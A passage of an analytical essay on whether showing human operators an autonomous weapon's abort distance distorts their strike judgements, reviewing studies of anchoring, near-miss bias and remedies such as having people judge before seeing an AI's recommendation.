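People can react within the ten seconds that Patriot crews had in 2003. Kunze's drivers had only seven, and they first touched the controls after a little over two. But the drivers could see a stopped vehicle through the windscreen, while a Patriot crew could see only the system's interpretation of its radar signals. To find out that the "missile" on the screen was a friendly aircraft, the crew would have needed evidence from another source, and ten seconds is barely enough time to call another unit.

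An abort condition wouldn't have supplied that evidence. If the Patriot display had read, "System would hold fire if the track were 20 per cent slower," the message could have been true and still have left the crew with the wrong identification and less time. This case resembles the radar failures in the rain rather than the braking limit that drivers learned to anticipate.

Unnecessary interventions are also far more harmful in air defence than in driving. A driver who brakes without needing to loses a second or two, so Seppelt and Lee could treat more braking during failures as an improvement. An air-defence crew that wrongly holds fire may let a real missile through. Driving studies seldom count needless takeovers as errors, but a test with weapon crews would have to count them.

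The driving results apply best to the minutes before an engagement. Kunze's drivers benefited from looking up while the fog was thickening, and some of Seppelt and Lee's drivers switched off the cruise control before the hardest braking. A Patriot crew that knew its system was confusing aircraft with missiles that morning could have left it in manual mode, or arranged in advance to check every track with a neighbouring unit. To do either, the crew would have needed a display that showed how reliable identification was under the current conditions, well before a track appeared.

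## Whether the number anchors or falsely reassures

An operator who reads "System would abort if a civilian were within 60 metres" could make two mistakes, even with perfect sensors. The first is anchoring. The operator may take 60 metres as a starting point, so that a civilian at 65 metres seems acceptable, and never ask whether 60 was the right limit. The second is near-miss bias, the tendency to read a narrowly avoided disaster as a sign of safety. The gap between the civilian and the limit may feel like proof that the safeguards work. Either mistake can happen without the other. For example, an operator could be very uneasy about a civilian at 65 metres and still never question the 60-metre limit.

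### The pull of a number already seen

*Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* describes the classic experiment, in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each person gave an estimate, they spun a wheel of fortune and asked whether the true percentage was above or below the number on the wheel. The median estimate was 25 for people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 for people who saw it stop at 65.

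Experts can be anchored too. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) summarises a study by Englich and colleagues (2006) in which experienced legal professionals threw two dice before choosing a criminal sentence. The sentences they chose moved towards the total on the dice.

A common explanation for anchoring is that people start from the number they have seen and adjust it until they reach something plausible. Adjusting takes effort, so they tend to stop too early. An operator who starts at 60 metres and asks whether 65 is all right would have little adjusting to do.

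An abort distance isn't random, though. If engineers calculated it from how far the weapon's fragments fly, an operator should give it some weight. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* makes a similar point about medicine, where well-founded base rates can guide clinicians who are deliberately given them as reference points. But an operator can still give the number too much weight, and the 60-metre line doesn't show how much is justified.

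### An AI's estimate and a ten-second countdown

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured this pull in people doing their own job. They asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the same people judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

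On average, the final estimates were about halfway between the person's original figure and the AI's. In a statistical model of the final estimate, the person's own figure had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Under the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. More experienced staff moved less from their original figures. For comparison, Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved only about 30 per cent of the way towards someone else's advice.

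Some of that 0.44 would probably have appeared even if everyone had ignored the AI, because a careful second look tends to bring people's estimates closer to the true percentage, and a fairly good AI's figure tends to be close to it too. But people also moved towards the AI's figure when it was worse than their own, which a second look doesn't explain as easily.

The AI's estimates made people more accurate on average. Their typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But treatment often depends on whether the figure is above or below 25 per cent, the level that one kind of DNA test requires. In 67 of the 560 judgements made with the AI, people moved their estimates across that line to agree with it. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38. In those 38 cases, the final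 estimates were off by an average of 19 points without the countdown and 28 with it.

A strike decision also depends on a threshold. Suppose an operator who hadn't seen the display would want any civilian to be at least 88 metres from this vehicle. If the operator moves that limit halfway towards the displayed 60 metres, it becomes 74. The operator would then approve a strike with the civilian at 75 metres that they would otherwise have vetoed, without having learned anything new about the danger.

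Anchoring on the system's 60-metre abort distance can make cautious operators more permissive, but it has almost no effect on operators who are already more permissive than the system. An operator who would have required 88 metres may now approve some strikes with a civilian between 60 and 88 metres away. An operator whose own limit would have been 40 metres has almost no decisions to change, because the system has already called off every strike in which it detected a civilian within 60 metres. Whether this does harm depends on whether 60 metres was a good limit. If it was, the cautious operator had been rejecting sound strikes.

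### Attempts to weaken the pull

The remedy with the most evidence is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's answers together with the image, while the others had to give a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's answers.

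The radiologists who gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer. They rarely revised their diagnoses, so they may have anchored on their own first answers. They also found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it, which is worrying if disagreement is meant to make an operator stop and call someone. But anchoring was minimal for findings that were critical or life-threatening to the dog, so people may resist a machine's answer better when they know the stakes are high.

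*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgements. In both, people who judged before seeing incorrect AI support were more accurate than people who judged after seeing it. When the support was correct, seeing it first helped in the smaller experiment, but the benefit was not significant in the larger one. For the people who judged first, these comparisons used only the judgements they made before seeing the AI's answer, so they don't show how well people would keep to a good judgement after seeing it.

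A designer could also keep the order of decisions the same and only show the number later. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made estimates after seeing an anchor either before or after the relevant information. Their estimates covered 51 per cent of the distance from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first and 68 per cent when it came last, so the delay weakened the anchor's effect but didn't remove it. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries swayed people's ratings more when they came before customers' reviews than after them. The reviews had the same influence in either position.

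Asking operators for their own estimate first can backfire if the software has access to it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of doctors working with an AI, the AI's output included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of sampled cases when the doctor went first, and in 3 per cent when the AI worked independently. An operator who enters 88 metres should therefore be sure that the software computed its 60 without using the 88.

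More time sometimes helps. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class while showing them an AI's prediction of "pass" or "fail". They told participants that the AI was 85 per cent accurate, but for 8 of the 36 students they had secretly reversed a correct prediction. People disagreed with these reversed predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had ten seconds per student, and 67 per cent of the time when they had 25. They disagreed with the other predictions about 10 per cent of the time however long they had, so the extra time seems to have helped specifically with the reversed ones.

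A follow-up with 479 people was less encouraging. One group got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and ten seconds when it was high. When the AI's confidence was low and its answer was wrong, this group was right 37.5 per cent of the time, about the same as groups whose time didn't depend on the AI's confidence. Another group, which had the same timing and was also told whether the AI's confidence was low or high, was right in 43.8 per cent of those cases. People who had 25 seconds but never saw the AI's prediction were right in 61.8 per cent of them. The best remedy therefore recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost when people saw the AI's wrong answers.

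Warnings about anchoring do very little. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) describes developers whose estimates moved strongly towards an anchor of two months despite warnings. Two other remedies have had some effect, though neither comes close to removing the bias. One is to have people look for reasons why their answer might be wrong. The counter-explanations that reduced doctors' over-reliance on an AI were similar, except that the doctors were given the reasons. The other remedy is to give people a new and more relevant number. For a strike, that could be the distance at which this weapon's fragments still injure people, printed next to the abort distance or instead of it.

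Designers have started to build such steps into medical software. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes prototypes in which ophthalmologists give their own assessment first, justify it, and then consider what they may have missed. But the study collected the doctors' opinions of these steps and didn't measure whether the steps reduced anchoring.

### Near misses that people count as successes

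Near-miss bias concerns how safe a situation feels, and researchers have studied it mostly with storms and engineering projects. The main experiments define a near miss as an event that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck, depending on the version. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both very differently from the one whose mission failed. They apparently judged the result and gave little weight to how it came about.

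In further studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course of action. In one task, they decided each day whether to drive a vehicle whose wheels might be damaged. Everyone received information about past failures and estimates of the damage, but Dillon and Tinsley withheld a paragraph about near misses from one group. People who had read about near misses chose the riskier option more readily.

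The reason seems to be that people with near-miss information felt the situation was less risky, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. If an operator's comfort doesn't come from a probability, then printing one next to the margin on a strike display might not reduce it. The operator might believe that there is an 11 per cent chance that the civilian is already inside the circle and feel just as comfortable as before.

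Experts show the bias too. OHS Online's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes a 2011 study by the same researchers, which found that both risk professionals and members of the public took less protective action against hurricanes and floods after near misses.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Participants ranged from novices to people with expertise, and their tasks included deciding whether to evacuate a house before a hurricane, whether to take a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and how to handle risk in deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the next danger and took more risk. Seeing it as a disaster that *almost* happened countered this underestimation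 and led people to take more precautions.

Dillon's *Close encounters* describes the same contrast as one between "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents can take this as evidence that the city is safe or that it was lucky, and the facts fit both readings. Dillon suspects that near misses change people's sense of how bad the consequences would be more than their sense of how likely the event is.

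### Two wordings for the same 15 metres

A designer could describe the civilian's position at 75 metres in either of two ways:

- "The safeguard had 15 metres to spare."
- "15 metres from a strike that should not happen."

The "to spare" and "should not happen" wordings use the same arithmetic. The "to spare" wording presents a disaster that did not happen, so the near-miss studies suggest that it would lead operators to approve more readily. The "should not happen" wording should counteract this effect because it presents a disaster that almost happened.

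That prediction goes well beyond the evidence. Tinsley and colleagues' participants learned about events in which something dangerous had actually come close. In the strike, nobody has walked to within 60 metres, and the software has only calculated what it would do if somebody did. An imagined civilian may provoke less feeling than a storm that turned away at the last moment. Participants in the hurricane tasks were also thinking about harm to their own households, whereas the operator is safe either way. A margin of 15 metres also doesn't show that a safeguard worked, because the abort rule was never triggered, and the phrase "to spare" wrongly implies that the rule prevented harm.

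There is some evidence that people react strongly to imagined closeness, at least when someone narrowly misses a prize. Dessalles (2011), in *Simplicity Effects in the Experience of Near-Miss*, showed 89 people pictures of lotteries in which a moving dot had stopped outside the winning zone, and asked them to rank how disappointed each loser would be. Even when the chance of winning was the same in every picture, people thought losers would be more disappointed if the dot had stopped close to the zone. They also expected more disappointment when the winning area was in one piece than when it was broken into several. A person 15 metres outside a single circle is also close to a simple shape, so an operator might react to the 15 metres and ignore whether the sensors are accurate to 2 metres or to 12. However, the study asked about disappointment at missing €1,000, which is very different from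 relief that nobody died.

Both wordings also imply that 60 metres is the right limit. "A strike that should not happen" even presents it as a moral fact, although the number may be a by-product of training data and no fixed distance settles what the law allows. An alarming sentence could therefore remove an operator's false reassurance while anchoring them more strongly to 60 metres. An operator who believes strikes become wrong at that distance has less reason to worry about someone at 80.

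### The hundredth margin

Participants in the near-miss studies thought about a few events. An operator might see hundreds of margins, and no experiment seems to have tested how people respond to near-miss statements after that much repetition.

The most obvious risk is that operators stop taking them seriously, because most strikes with narrow margins will turn out fine. Suppose that 2 per cent of the strikes proposed with a 15-metre margin are in fact mistakes. The chance that an operator sees 30 of them in a row without a mistake is 0.98 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 55 per cent. More than half of such operators would have a spotless record, and could easily conclude that 15 metres is plenty. (In practice, some of the others would also think they had one, since crews often don't learn what a strike did.)

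Research on repeated warnings and close calls is mixed. Dillon recounts a study of two 1996 hurricanes. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead, but that false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions when Fran approached later. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only one false alarm, not many. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* reports that some studies of farmers find more caution after a close call and others find less, and that there is some evidence the extra caution wears off.

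Repetition also can't be relied on to teach operators when the system's number is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions, and physicians generally get more feedback than strike crews.

Alarming wording that doesn't wear off can cause the opposite error, needless aborts. With the same 2 per cent of mistakes, an operator whom the wording makes more nervous but no better at spotting mistakes would stop about 49 sound strikes for every wrong one. The hurricane research is little help in estimating how often this would happen, because it treats extra precautions as the better response. Boarding up a house for a storm that misses wastes a weekend, but a needless abort may leave a rocket launcher free to fire.

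The closest evidence on needless rejection comes from the larger of Rastogi and colleagues' experiments. People who had extra time only when the AI was unsure, and who didn't know why, agreed with its confident predictions 84 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent in the groups with other timings. Rastogi and colleagues suspect the long pauses on doubtful cases made the AI seem worse than it was. An alarming sentence on every narrow margin could likewise make an autonomous system seem worse than it is. It would probably be better to reserve such wording for margins smaller than the likely error in the readings, where the operator has something to check.

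### Whether hiding the number would help

Defenders of the display are right that a hidden abort distance still governs the system and that the operator can't object to it. This follows from how the system works and needs no experiment. But an operator who has never seen the 60-metre figure can still apply a limit of 88 metres and veto the strike. Hiding the number keeps the operator's judgement separate from the software's, which is the main reason for having an operator.

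A stronger reply is that operators may anchor on the recommendation itself. Rastogi and colleagues' results support this directly, because their participants saw only "pass" or "fail", with no number or explanation, and still did much worse than people working alone when the AI was wrong. Removing the abort distance from a screen that shows "Strike proposed" would leave that anchor in place. Nobody seems to have measured whether adding the distance strengthens or weakens the anchoring. It could do either, since an operator might settle on a precise number or dispute it.

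Defenders can also argue that better design would reduce the effect. Showing intervals has helped people understand explanations, but those experiments didn't measure anchoring, and "within 60 metres" still shows operators the number 60. Researchers have tested changing "did not happen" to "almost happened" for hurricanes and oil rigs, but not for an automated system's margin. Delaying the number has much better support, from studies of radiologists, legal judgements and ordinary estimates, although none of the people studied had a weapon waiting for their decision.

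Showing the number later also addresses part of the objection to hiding it. Operators who enter their own limit first can judge independently and still see the system's figure afterwards. A ten-second engagement is too short for this, but the crew could instead write down a minimum distance for each weapon and type of street the day before, before seeing the system's figures.
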